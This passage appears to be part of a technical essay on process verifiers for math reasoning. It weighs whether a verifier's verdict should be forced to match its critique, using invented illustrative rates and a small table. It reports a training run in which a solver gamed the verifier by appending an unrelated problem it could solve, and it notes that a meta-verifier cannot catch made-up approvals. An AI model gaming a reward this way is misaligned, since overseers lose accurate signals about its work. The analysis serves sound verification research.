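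If a verdict has to follow its critique, it will be wrong when the critique is wrong. Without that requirement, the verdict is sometimes more accurate than the critique. On ProcessBench, the labels-only verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained beat the one that explained its labels, although GenPRM showed the opposite.

With the invented rates used earlier, labels are right on 77% of steps, and replacing every label with the critique's conclusion would raise this to 80%. Right critiques are four times as common as wrong ones, so the replacement helps only if labels contradict wrong critiques at less than four times the rate for right ones. If labels contradicted 20% of wrong critiques and 5% of right ones, the replacement would make no difference.

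The direction matters too. Take 1,000 steps, 7.7% of them flawed, and replace the label wherever it contradicts the critique:

| Contradictions replaced | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting: the label changes to "incorrect" | 3 | 9 |
| Rejecting: the label changes to "correct" | 37 | 1 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from correcting rejections that the critique doesn't support. When the critique alleges a flaw but the verifier accepts the step, a second check makes more sense than forcing a rejection, which would do more harm than good.

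Replacing labels also makes the remaining errors harder to find. In the example, 20 of every 100 labels would still be wrong, but none would contradict its critique, so checking for contradictions would not reveal them.

A verifier and its critique can also agree and both be wrong. During one training run by Rahman and colleagues, the solver learned to follow its failed attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier gave it full marks while the solver's accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A critique that approved the added problem would have agreed with that verdict. Restricting the solver's output to one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

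The objection has good answers, but they fit some remedies better than others. If the reference labels are right, a training-data filter that requires both a matching label and a supporting critique discards a chain with a bad critique rather than making the label follow the critique. The verifier then learns from cases in which the critique and the label reach the same right conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* provides some evidence that this kind of pressure need not reduce accuracy, since its scores stayed as accurate while the ratings of its reasons rose.

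A wrong verdict is also easier to correct when it comes with a reason. If a verifier rejects "17 × 6 = 102" and gives the product as 108, a program can refute that reason, which it couldn't do if the verifier had output only "incorrect".

A critique that agrees with the verdict may still not be the reason for it. A verifier under pressure to make the two agree could produce the verdict first and then a critique to fit it, and a masked reader wouldn't detect this. The meta-verifier checks whether alleged flaws exist, so it would catch an invented flaw, but it would miss an invented approval because its instructions are to treat any analysis that finds no defects as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors.
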